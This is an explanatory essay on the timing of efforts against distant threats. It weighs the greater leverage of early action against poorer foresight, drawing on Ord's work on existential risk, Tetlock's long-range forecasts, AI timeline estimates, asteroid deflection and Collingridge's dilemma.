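# When to act on distant threats: leverage, foresight and the case for building capacity

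## What is gained and lost by acting long before a threat arrives?

A long-range threat is a possible catastrophe that people expect years or decades from now, without knowing its date or form. Examples include a pandemic from an engineered pathogen and the loss of control over a future artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, foundations and researchers who take such a threat seriously have to decide when to work on it as well as how. An action's lead time is the time between the action and the moment people must face the threat. With a long lead time, a small effort can change a great deal, because most of the choices that will shape the outcome have not yet been made. But people who act that early know less about what is coming and may well prepare for the wrong thing.

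Much of the writing on this trade-off comes from people who worry about existential risk. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses the term for risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out would also count. A dark age that eventually ended would not, however terrible it was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in *Existential Risk*, is nearly the same and covers any threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of what it could have become.

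A town can build higher walls after a flood, but an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. As Ord points out, protection against it has to come beforehand, from foresight rather than trial and error. But people lack foresight about distant events. Lesser long-range threats raise the same problem in a milder form, since a society that guesses wrong about them may get another try.

### Nearsightedness

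Work on existential risk will probably go on for decades. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord (2014) asked which parts of that work are worth more if people do them early and which are worth more if they do them later.

Ord imagines someone who considers AI the largest source of existential risk and so spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. That work could be wasted in several ways. AI may turn out not to have been the most critical risk, or she may have worked on the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers may have been about to solve her problem in their ordinary work. Or perhaps she should have worked on regulating AI research instead. Later in the essay, Ord adds a milder loss, which is that she may have done slowly, by hand, what better tools would have made easy a few years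 on.

Ord criticises her for putting herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck" when she could have done the same work later, with a better idea of what was most important. His criticism is about the odds she accepted at the start, not her failure to see the future, so it holds even if her gamble happens to succeed.

He calls the underlying defect nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less clearly people see its form, its likelihood and the best ways to address it. The form can depend on when the threat arrives, which is easy to miss. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of climate change. If climate change does great damage within the next decade, the cause will probably be unforeseen feedback effects rather than gradual warming from industrial emissions. Someone who identifies the right threat but misjudges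 its timing can therefore prepare for the wrong mechanism.

AI is a less hypothetical example. Ord observes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nine years earlier there were no large language models, and no transformers, the type of neural network they run on. A safety researcher who tailored her work to the leading systems at the start of 2017 would soon have seen transformers displace them. Some of what she learned may have carried over, but her work would no longer have closely fitted the leading systems.

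In the 2014 essay, Ord called it quite plausible that, because of nearsightedness about the future, specific research done then could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This was a considered guess, and he offered no measurements to support it. He also did not think it settled the matter, because an early start can help correct a wrong course, build skills, gather money and supporters, and leave enough time for work that has to be done in sequence.

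The researcher in Ord's example does targeted work, which addresses a particular threat or remedy. Ord calls this "object-level" or "direct" work. Other work builds capacity, meaning resources that people can use against many threats, such as knowledge, skilled people, money, institutions and general-purpose technology. Nearsightedness is mainly a problem for targeted work.

People who study technology policy know a similar problem. In 1980 the sociologist David Collingridge observed that society can control a technology while it is young but does not yet know its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* starts from this observation.

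### Leverage times accuracy

The simplest way to put the two sides together is to multiply them. Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome, if it is aimed at the right thing. Accuracy is the chance that effort spent now turns out to be aimed at the right threat in the right way. Then, for targeted work,

value = leverage × accuracy.

Other writers use "leverage" more broadly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on AI, defines it as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes about, which already includes the chance that the strategy misses. Keeping leverage separate from that chance makes it easier to see why the two pull in opposite directions.

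The numbers in this table are invented. One unit of leverage is what a well-aimed month of work achieves one year before the threat arrives.

| Lead time | Leverage | Accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Thirty years before a threat arrives, a month of well-aimed work would do ten times as much good as a month in the final year, but work done that early has only a 5% chance of being well aimed. One year ahead, people know almost exactly what they face but can no longer do much about it. A month of work is worth most ten years ahead, when it has a 30% chance of being well aimed and, if it is, would do four times as much good as a month in the final year.

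An accuracy of 0.05 does not require much pessimism, because Ord's researcher needs four things to be on target: the right risk, the right part of it, a problem that others would not have solved anyway, and the right kind of remedy. Suppose, for illustration, that each has the same chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. If that chance is 47 per cent, the product is 0.05, so a person with nearly even odds on each question has only one chance in twenty of doing useful targeted work on a distant threat. At 74 per cent a step the product is 0.3, and reaching 0.9 takes about 97 per cent a step.

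(Redundant work is an awkward member of this list, since it does hit the target. It changes nothing because someone else would have hit it too. One could just as well count that as a loss of leverage, provided one does not count it twice.)

The best moment in the table lies in the middle because waiting eventually adds little accuracy, while leverage can fall all the way to zero as the threat closes in. Accuracy is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. At 0.05 it can double several times, so waiting a few years can be worth a great deal. At 0.9 it can grow by only another ninth, however long anyone waits. Ord discusses the danger of waiting too long in *Broad Timelines*. He thinks people who wait for the uncertainty about advanced AI to resolve will find that it is too late for all but the most knee-jerk responses.

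Waiting increases the value of acting as long as accuracy grows by a larger percentage than leverage falls. If value is leverage times accuracy, V = L × A, and all three change with time, then taking logarithms and differentiating gives V′/V = L′/L + A′/A, so value peaks when the two rates are equal. In the invented example, between thirty and ten years before the threat arrives, accuracy grows by an average of about 9 per cent a year and leverage falls by about 4.5 per cent, so waiting increases value. Between ten years and one, accuracy grows faster, at 13 per cent a year, but leverage falls by about 14 per cent, so waiting slightly reduces value.

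The rule is for short steps, such as a single year. Over longer steps, percentages mislead, and one has to compare the factors by which accuracy and leverage change. From ten years before the threat to one, accuracy triples but leverage falls to a quarter, so waiting loses more than it gains, even though a 200 per cent rise in accuracy looks larger than a 75 per cent drop in leverage.

### How much hangs on the numbers

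The model doesn't always favor an intermediate date. If accuracy thirty years ahead were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the earliest date would have the highest value, 1.5. Any accuracy above 0.12 would make that date the best choice. The case for waiting in this example therefore depends on telling a chance of one in twenty from a chance of one in eight, which hardly anyone can do for a catastrophe three decades away.

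Leverage falls by a factor of 2.5 between thirty and ten years before a threat arrives, so waiting those twenty years is worthwhile only if accuracy improves by more than that factor.

The nearest thing to a published estimate is in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The report models the value of extra work on AI safety, comparing scenarios in which human-level AI comes within twenty years with scenarios in which it comes in twenty to seventy years. The value of a little extra work on a problem is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. That chance is proportional to n/r, where r is all the work the problem will ever receive before people need the solution, and n, the nearsightedness factor, measures how relevant today's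 work will prove to be. This factor is a multiplier, like accuracy above, but it is a sliding scale rather than a probability of a hit. That is arguably more realistic, since work that is slightly off target usually retains some use.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute how much larger n is for the early scenarios than for the late ones. Five answered without discussing it first, giving 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, a median of 1.5. One of the five thought present work was better suited to the distant case than to the near one.

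Two colleagues who considered this problem at the same time, and discussed it with each other, recorded estimates that support opposite advice. If accuracy grows only 1.5 times between thirty years and ten, below the threshold of 2.5, then an accuracy of 0.3 at ten years implies 0.2 at thirty. Early work is then worth 2.0 against 1.2 for later work, which favors acting now. If nearsightedness reduces accuracy by a factor of ten, as Ord suggested it might, accuracy at thirty years is 0.03 and early work is worth only 0.3, which favors waiting.

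The comparison is loose because Cotton-Barratt's respondents compared two possible arrival dates for AI, with the work done today in both cases, whereas Ord compared early and late work on the same threat. His figure of a tenth also includes the gain from better tools. The leverage figures are also made up. But these differences are too small to explain all of the disagreement, and five off-the-cuff answers cannot settle it. How steeply nearsightedness lowers the value of early work is a factual question, and the whole choice between acting and waiting depends on it.

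### What the model leaves out

To use the table, people must know which row they are in. In 2014 Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among those on a list of the "Top 100" researchers in the field. He therefore worked with a horizon of 25 to 35 years. In *Broad Timelines* his own median is 2038, for a more demanding threshold: AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave the same date to Wiblin (2026) in an interview that July. But his 80 per cent probability range runs from 3 years to 100, which covers most of the table and another seventy years beyond it.

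The model also assumes that accuracy improves by itself while people wait. Sometimes it does, as when a technology matures in public, but in other cases someone has to do the research. Ord makes an exception to his own advice for this reason: some specialist research may have to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. That research helps target later work, so a table that counts only direct hits undervalues it.

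Comparing a month of work worth 0.5 now with one worth 1.2 in twenty years assumes that the month can be saved until then. Money in a fund may still be available, but a researcher's time can't be stored. One reader who replied to Ord in 2014 stressed this point, arguing that it can be good to use what one has while one has it, because the movement might disband or its members might lose interest. If someone can work on the problem only this year, a month of their work is worth 0.5 now and nothing if they wait.

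This may not hold if she can turn this year's work into something that lasts and does not depend on this year's forecasts. She could train people, raise money or build an organisation, and let others decide how to use them much closer to the event. Ord thought that such general resources are especially resistant to nearsightedness, because people can apply them to whatever the most important final steps turn out to be. If he is right, the 0.05 in the table's top row applies only to targeted work, and she can still use some of the leverage that comes with thirty years of lead time. Do some kinds of early work avoid the loss of accuracy, or do they only delay the choice of a target?

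## How quickly does foresight fade with distance?

Ord and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed about how much value early work loses to nearsightedness, and all of them were guessing. Old forecasts should help settle the matter, because people have long made predictions ten or more years ahead, and researchers can now check the many whose target dates have passed.

A planner can be wrong about whether a threat will come, when it will come, what form it will take, and what would stop it. Someone who worried about North Korea in 1997, for instance, had to judge whether it would build a nuclear weapon, in which decade, what sort of danger the weapon would pose, and whether sanctions or a treaty could prevent it. Researchers who score old forecasts have almost always checked only whether the predicted event happened and when.

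### Expert forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on horizons beyond ten years comes from forecasts about world politics that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

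Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each year they estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Across the two years, 15 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation and nine as experts on borders, because they had worked or published on the subject.

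Tetlock used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

When events are rare, 0.25 is a poor score, since anyone who always answers "no" will beat it. A fairer benchmark is a forecaster who gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the benchmark takes some skill.

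| Horizon | Nuclear: benchmark | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Borders: benchmark | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grow with distance in every column, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes the benchmark worse too. The share of the benchmark's error that forecasters avoided is therefore a more informative measure. The proliferation experts avoided about two-thirds of it at ten years and half at 25. On borders, both experts and others avoided a little over a third at ten years and about an eighth at 25.

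As the horizon grew from ten to 25 years, the forecasters' advantage shrank by a factor of about 1.3 on one subject and about 3 on the other. (Both ratios are rough because the published scores have only two decimals.) In the previous section's invented example, waiting was better only if accuracy improved by a factor of more than 2.5, which falls between these two ratios. The comparison is loose, because an advantage over a benchmark is not the same as the chance that a piece of work is well aimed. But it suggests that foresight fades at different rates for different subjects, and that a planner needs to ask how predictable her particular subject is.

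Nuclear weapons are easier to foresee than border changes. One explanation that Tetlock and colleagues consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has comparably firm principles for the politics of secession. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006.

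Those three countries are also the only ones on the list that became declared nuclear powers, so the nuclear result depends on very few events. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of all their answers were zero. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of succeeding, and he and his colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

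They also extended the curves to 50 and 100 years. On that projection, the proliferation experts would still beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent after a century, but forecasts about borders would stop beating it soon after 50 years. A constant 50 per cent forecast is easy to beat. It scores 0.25, where lower is better, while always answering "no" scored 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions. A forecaster can therefore beat 0.25 comfortably without telling a planner anything useful.

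Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to score than forecasts on either subject. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13 per cent. No one used them, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse on the combined ten- and 25-year forecasts, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73. We cannot tell from one outcome whether 5 or 13 per cent was the more sensible estimate. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

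### Shorter horizons

People often cite Tetlock's earlier book on the same project, from 2005, for the claim that expert foresight declines towards chance within about five years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) checked the book's scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The book's discrimination score measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. For experts, it fell from 0.027 on questions one or two years ahead to 0.021 on questions mostly three to five years ahead. This means their forecasts accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and about 13 per cent at the longer one.

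The decline is gradual, but experts could account for only a sixth of what happened within two years, so their foresight had little room to fall.

Muehlhauser also reports unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50 per cent no more often than chance. The best performers, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, did much better than chance a year out, and about as well as they did four months before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy fading fairly slowly over longer periods. But extrapolating from one year to ten is a big step.

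### Forecasts of technology

Long-range threats often depend on technologies that do not exist yet, so technology forecasts are more relevant here than forecasts about elections or borders. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

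They also assessed whether predicted events happened separately from whether the dates were right. Forecasts that relied on experts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately. So a planner might reasonably trust specialists who say a technology is coming but doubt the year they give. Moving every predicted date by the same amount would not correct the errors, because forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

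Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the article, also wrote a related report for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them against later events. The team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would prove accurate. A forecast's horizon affects its accuracy on average but is little help in judging any single forecast.

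In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate these forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely, so Kahn and Wiener had been badly overconfident. Their forecasts about computers and communication did better, with about 80 per cent correct. Fye and colleagues also found better forecasts for computers and robots than for other technologies, but could not explain the difference from their data.

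None of this evidence shows how forecast accuracy changes between ten and thirty years out. To help fill that gap, Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins to score at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Muehlhauser picked the source documents, looking for authors who had worked seriously, for a demanding audience, with real decisions at stake. But when the study arrived in 2018, he found that its scoring gave strange results.

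Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Mullins scored it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The comparison also included forecasts that didn't predict when something would first happen, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Many of these received a timing error of zero. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

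### Why so few forecasts can be scored

His wider conclusion was that we can learn very little from past long-range forecasts, and most of his reasons concern how people wrote them down. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. Another from the same year was for a central data store with "wide access", which could have come true in several decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions.

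Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if nobody collects the right figures. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins found for checking it disagreed, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters also left out how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, she was well calibrated if she gave each of them even odds, but overconfident if she was 90 per cent sure. Without a benchmark, nobody can tell skill from a habit of predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser rejected the random-guessing benchmarks used by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues.

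A well-designed experiment would avoid these problems, but it would take at least ten years to produce its first result, and few people have started one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for public forecasting data and found very little with horizons of more than a year.

These studies also did not measure how well people identify threats or choose remedies for them, and better record-keeping would not fill that gap. To make a question scorable, its author has to decide in advance what form the event will take. Tetlock gave his forecasters a list of countries and a definition of a declared nuclear power. He did not ask them to name the dangers that would matter most in 2022, or to say which policies would keep a given country from building a bomb. Ord's imaginary safety researcher has to identify the threat and choose a remedy herself.

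The published scores probably overstate a planner's foresight, because well-aimed work also requires predicting what form a threat will take and what remedy it will need. But a planner can spend months on a question that Tetlock's volunteers answered in a minute, and nobody knows how much the extra thought would help.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

The forecast dates for AI have not arrived yet, so we can observe only how the forecasts have changed. The survey that Ord cited in 2014 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was then 26 years away. The evidence of later changes comes mostly from the forecasts collected in Ord's *Broad Timelines*.

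The biggest shift happened on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Within five years, the average time its forecasters expected to wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) dropped from about 50 years to about five. Only five years of that drop came from the passage of time, and the other 40 or so came from forecasters changing their minds.

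AI researchers' forecasts have moved less. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had presented work at the main AI conferences and asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait shortened by about 30 per cent between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That is a large change for one year, but the dates that the group as a whole found credible still ranged from a few years to centuries away.

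Individual forecasters have revised their dates in different directions. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs much sooner than Ege Erdil did. Since then Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved his dates later, while Erdil has moved his earlier. Kokotajlo's median is now 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, so even a forecaster known for early dates gives a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than about 25 years.

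These revisions don't necessarily show that the earlier forecasts were bad, because a big revision can be the right response to surprising evidence, and a forecast that never changes can still be wrong throughout. The forecasts also use different thresholds, from "roughly human level" to "every task", so some of the apparent disagreement is about definitions.

The vagueness that spoiled the 1964 forecasts is already a problem for the 2014 survey. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the leading AI systems should count as AGI. If they do, the survey's median of 2040 was about fourteen years too late. Ord would set the bar a bit higher, though he agrees that the question is debatable. His own median, for AI with much more drastic effects, is 2038, only two years earlier than the survey's. Someone scoring the survey today could call it badly wrong or still on course, depending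 on the threshold.

Over twelve years, foresight about AI has improved much more on the form of the threat than on its date. Safety researchers can now test their ideas on the leading systems, so they know far more about the form and have a better chance of finding remedies that work. But Ord's 80 per cent range for the date still spans almost a century, and all the leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023 had 80 per cent ranges at least fifty years wide. Planners who wait for the date to become clear may therefore wait long after the form is clear enough to work on.

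### Accuracy from waiting and accuracy from research

Much of what people now know about the form of advanced AI reached outsiders simply because time passed. The same happens in forecasting tournaments. Just before a question closed in the Good Judgment Project, nearly everyone was on the right side of 50 per cent, including the people who had been no better than chance a year before. Forecasters can gain this kind of accuracy just by waiting, but it tends to come when little time is left to use it.

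People can also improve a forecast while the event is still far away. In Tetlock's nuclear questions, experts looking 25 years ahead had a smaller average error (0.05) than non-experts looking ten years ahead (0.06), even though the 25-year questions were harder. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the people who became experts may have been better forecasters anyway. On questions about borders, expertise made no difference.

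Pooling forecasts costs less than training specialists. Tetlock and colleagues found that the average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's on both subjects, and the gains were largest at 25 years. They also cite research in which training forecasters improved accuracy by 8 to 12 per cent and selecting the best ones improved it by 25 to 40 per cent, but only over short ranges.

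The choice between waiting and doing research then depends on whether the relevant facts exist yet. In 1997, someone studying proliferation could learn which governments had weapons programmes, which of them felt threatened, and how far outside pressure might restrain them. Those facts remained relevant for 25 years. But AI researchers in 2014 could not have studied transformers, which had not yet been invented.

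## Why can early action achieve more?

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to foresee, so early work on it is worth doing only if it achieves a great deal when it does address the right problem. For most threats, nobody can measure how much more an early start achieves, but for asteroids we can calculate it fairly exactly from orbital mechanics.

### A small push on an asteroid

An asteroid hits Earth only if both reach the same point in space at the same time. Earth moves by its own radius in about three and a half minutes, so delaying the asteroid by a few minutes can turn a hit into a miss.

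A spacecraft can cause that delay by hitting the asteroid along its direction of travel. The collision changes the asteroid's speed slightly, which changes the size of its orbit and the time it takes to complete each lap. The error then builds up lap after lap. On a nearly circular orbit, a change in speed of Δv alters the orbit's size by a fraction 2Δv/v, where v is the asteroid's speed. The time per lap grows as the 3/2 power of the orbit's size, so it changes by a fraction 3Δv/v. After a time t, the asteroid is therefore off its old schedule by a distance of about

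d ≈ 3 × Δv × t.

If d has to equal Earth's radius, 6,378 km, then the necessary push is

Δv ≈ 7 cm per second ÷ (lead time in years).

The asteroid needs a push of about 7 centimetres per second one year before impact, 7 millimetres per second ten years before, and a little over 2 millimetres per second thirty years before. Leverage here is proportional to lead time, so it falls threefold as lead time shrinks from thirty years to ten. That is close to the factor of 2.5 in the invented example at the start.

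The rule is approximate. Earth's gravity pulls asteroids in, so the real push has to be somewhat larger, and a push within about one orbit of impact leaves no time for the delay to build up. The push needed also varies between asteroids, and *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) describes calculations in which some needed an order of magnitude more or less than others.

Larger asteroids are also harder to divert. In *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids*, Ahrens and Harris (1992) concluded that a rocket-launched mass could divert an object about 100 metres across, but that only nuclear explosions seemed practical for larger ones. In a NASA report the same year, they estimated the explosive energy needed at a few kilotons of TNT for an asteroid 100 metres across, megatons for 1 km and gigatons for 10 km. Each tenfold increase in diameter means a thousand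 times more mass. Even these estimates assume that the spacecraft arrives years to decades before impact.

### Is it going to hit?

This all assumes people know the asteroid is on course for Earth. Early observations determine an orbit only roughly, so astronomers calculate a band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. The chance of impact is roughly the share of that band that Earth covers. New observations narrow the band, so as long as Earth remains inside it, Earth's share grows and the probability rises. If the band shrinks enough to exclude Earth, the probability drops to almost zero.

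Asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, followed this pattern. Astronomers found it in December 2024, and its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 climbed to 3.1 per cent, or 1 in 32, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first threat notice in response. By the end of February 2025 astronomers had ruled out a collision with Earth. Of 32 asteroids with that probability, 31 should miss, and many of those would show the same climb first, so the climb did not mean that a collision was becoming inevitable.

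Launching a deflection mission at the peak would have been premature. Astronomers took about two months of the eight years to rule out an Earth impact, so waiting for them reduced the leverage by about 2 per cent. Pushing an asteroid whose orbit is poorly known could also make it hit Earth when it would otherwise have missed.

They still could not rule out an impact on the Moon, which could have endangered satellites and astronauts. The chance of one was 4 per cent when the asteroid faded from view. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) recounts that most people assumed it would not be visible again until 2028. By then only four or five years would have remained before the possible impact, and any push to deflect the asteroid would have had to be 1.6 to 2 times as large as in early 2025.

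An international team found a way to learn sooner. They worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope, built to look at distant galaxies, might just detect the asteroid during two short windows in February 2026, and it did. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* puts the asteroid's closest approach at 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. The new data cut the uncertainty more than thirtyfold, so it must have been at least 24,000 km before, about seven times the width of the Moon.

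Lead time before an asteroid impact is usable only once someone has found the asteroid. Nobody spotted the roughly 20-metre object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 until it entered the atmosphere, so even a perfect deflection system would have been useless against it. Sky surveys add usable lead time, and the longer astronomers follow an object, the better they know its orbit. A survey that finds an asteroid decades early can therefore increase both leverage and the accuracy of predictions about its path.

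Engineers can also test a method before they know which asteroid they will need it for. In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. By the rule above, a push of that size would move a similar asteroid by one Earth radius in about 25 years. Much of the push came from the recoil of rubble flying off the surface, which was hard to predict without a test. DART therefore improved the odds that a later deflection mission will work.

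### Technologies that become hard to change

People lose the chance to steer a new technology as they come to depend on it, though no equation describes how quickly. A city can restrict cars fairly easily when few people own one. Once homes, jobs and shops all depend on driving, the same restriction means rebuilding much of the city. This entrenchment makes late control slow and expensive. It is one half of Collingridge's dilemma; the other is that people don't yet know a technology's harms while it is young.

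Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge regarded error as unavoidable. He wanted society to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, rather than try to forecast better. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". A country with many small power stations can reverse its choice of one design more easily than a country with a few huge plants, although it gives up some economies of scale. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

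He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build generous capacity, just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand grows as the planners expected. The forecast then looks accurate partly because people acted on it.

If Collingridge's remedy works, leverage falls more slowly and less is lost by waiting. In the invented example, a well-aimed month of work one year ahead achieves a tenth of what it would achieve thirty years ahead. If flexible technology raised that fraction to a half, a month in the final year would be worth nine times as much as one thirty years earlier. One good use of early effort is therefore to make technology flexible, so that later effort stays effective.

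Some technologies can still be controlled late. Manufacturers had used CFCs, which destroy ozone, in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before governments agreed to limit them in 1987. The phase-out succeeded partly because industry found substitutes. How entrenched a technology is depends more on the cost of replacing it than on its age.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. They also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems like climate change that seem to need fast, sweeping action. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a problem to solve at all. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he thinks it is hubris to look for the right moment to intervene, because nobody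 controls history in that way. He would rather have institutions that adapt quickly, and he notes that firefighters can train for an airliner hitting a nuclear plant without predicting that one will.

That example works because aircraft have crashed before and firefighters know roughly what a crash involves. It is less useful for a danger that has no precedent. Collingridge's remedy has a similar limit, since it relies on people noticing a mistake and correcting it, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe.

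### Work that has to happen in sequence

Early work can also matter because some jobs take a long time however many people join in. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, for example. Ord uses the term "serial depth" for the number of stages that people must complete one after another. If a threat calls for deep and novel research, with each result building on the last, extra staff may not be able to make up for a late start.

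Suppose, with invented figures, that a project contains six years of strictly sequential work and another 24 person-years that people can share out. With n people, it takes

6 + 24/n years.

One person needs 30 years, four people need 12, and 24 people need 7. A thousand people still need slightly more than 6. These figures are optimistic because they ignore the time that large teams lose to coordination.

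Leverage then disappears suddenly, unlike in the asteroid case. A big enough team can still finish comfortably with ten years left, but no team can finish in five, so starting that late has no value unless a partial solution is useful. A planner who knew the serial depth and the date of the threat could safely wait until shortly before it became too late to finish, but with long-range threats she knows neither.

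Ord is less sure about serial depth than about his other reasons for starting early. He accepts that leaving all the research to the final year would be foolish, but he doesn't know how many years ahead it has to start. The business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. If research on existential risk is similar, serial depth is a reason to start a few years ahead, but not much of a reason to start thirty years ahead. Fundamental science may well have greater serial depth than a business project, but nobody has measured how much greater. An early start also does no good if the first stages turn out to be groundwork for the wrong research.

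### Szilard and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard began acting on the danger of nuclear weapons eleven years before anyone built one. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She asked whether he had foreseen a disruptive technology and reduced its risks. Her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked, appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

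Szilard showed impressive foresight in predicting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such a bomb could be critical in the conflict with Germany. But his earliest action, secretly patenting the chain reaction in 1934, achieved little. It is unclear whether he meant the patent to keep the idea from spreading or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

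Szilard's later campaign for secrecy was more effective. After chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, he pressed other physicists not to publish sensitive results. He and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be cautious about the chance of a chain reaction, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

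Many physicists held back results. But the campaign needed everyone's cooperation, and it largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to Grace, that paper led several world powers to start weapons programmes. She thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though the Germans fell so far behind the Americans for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

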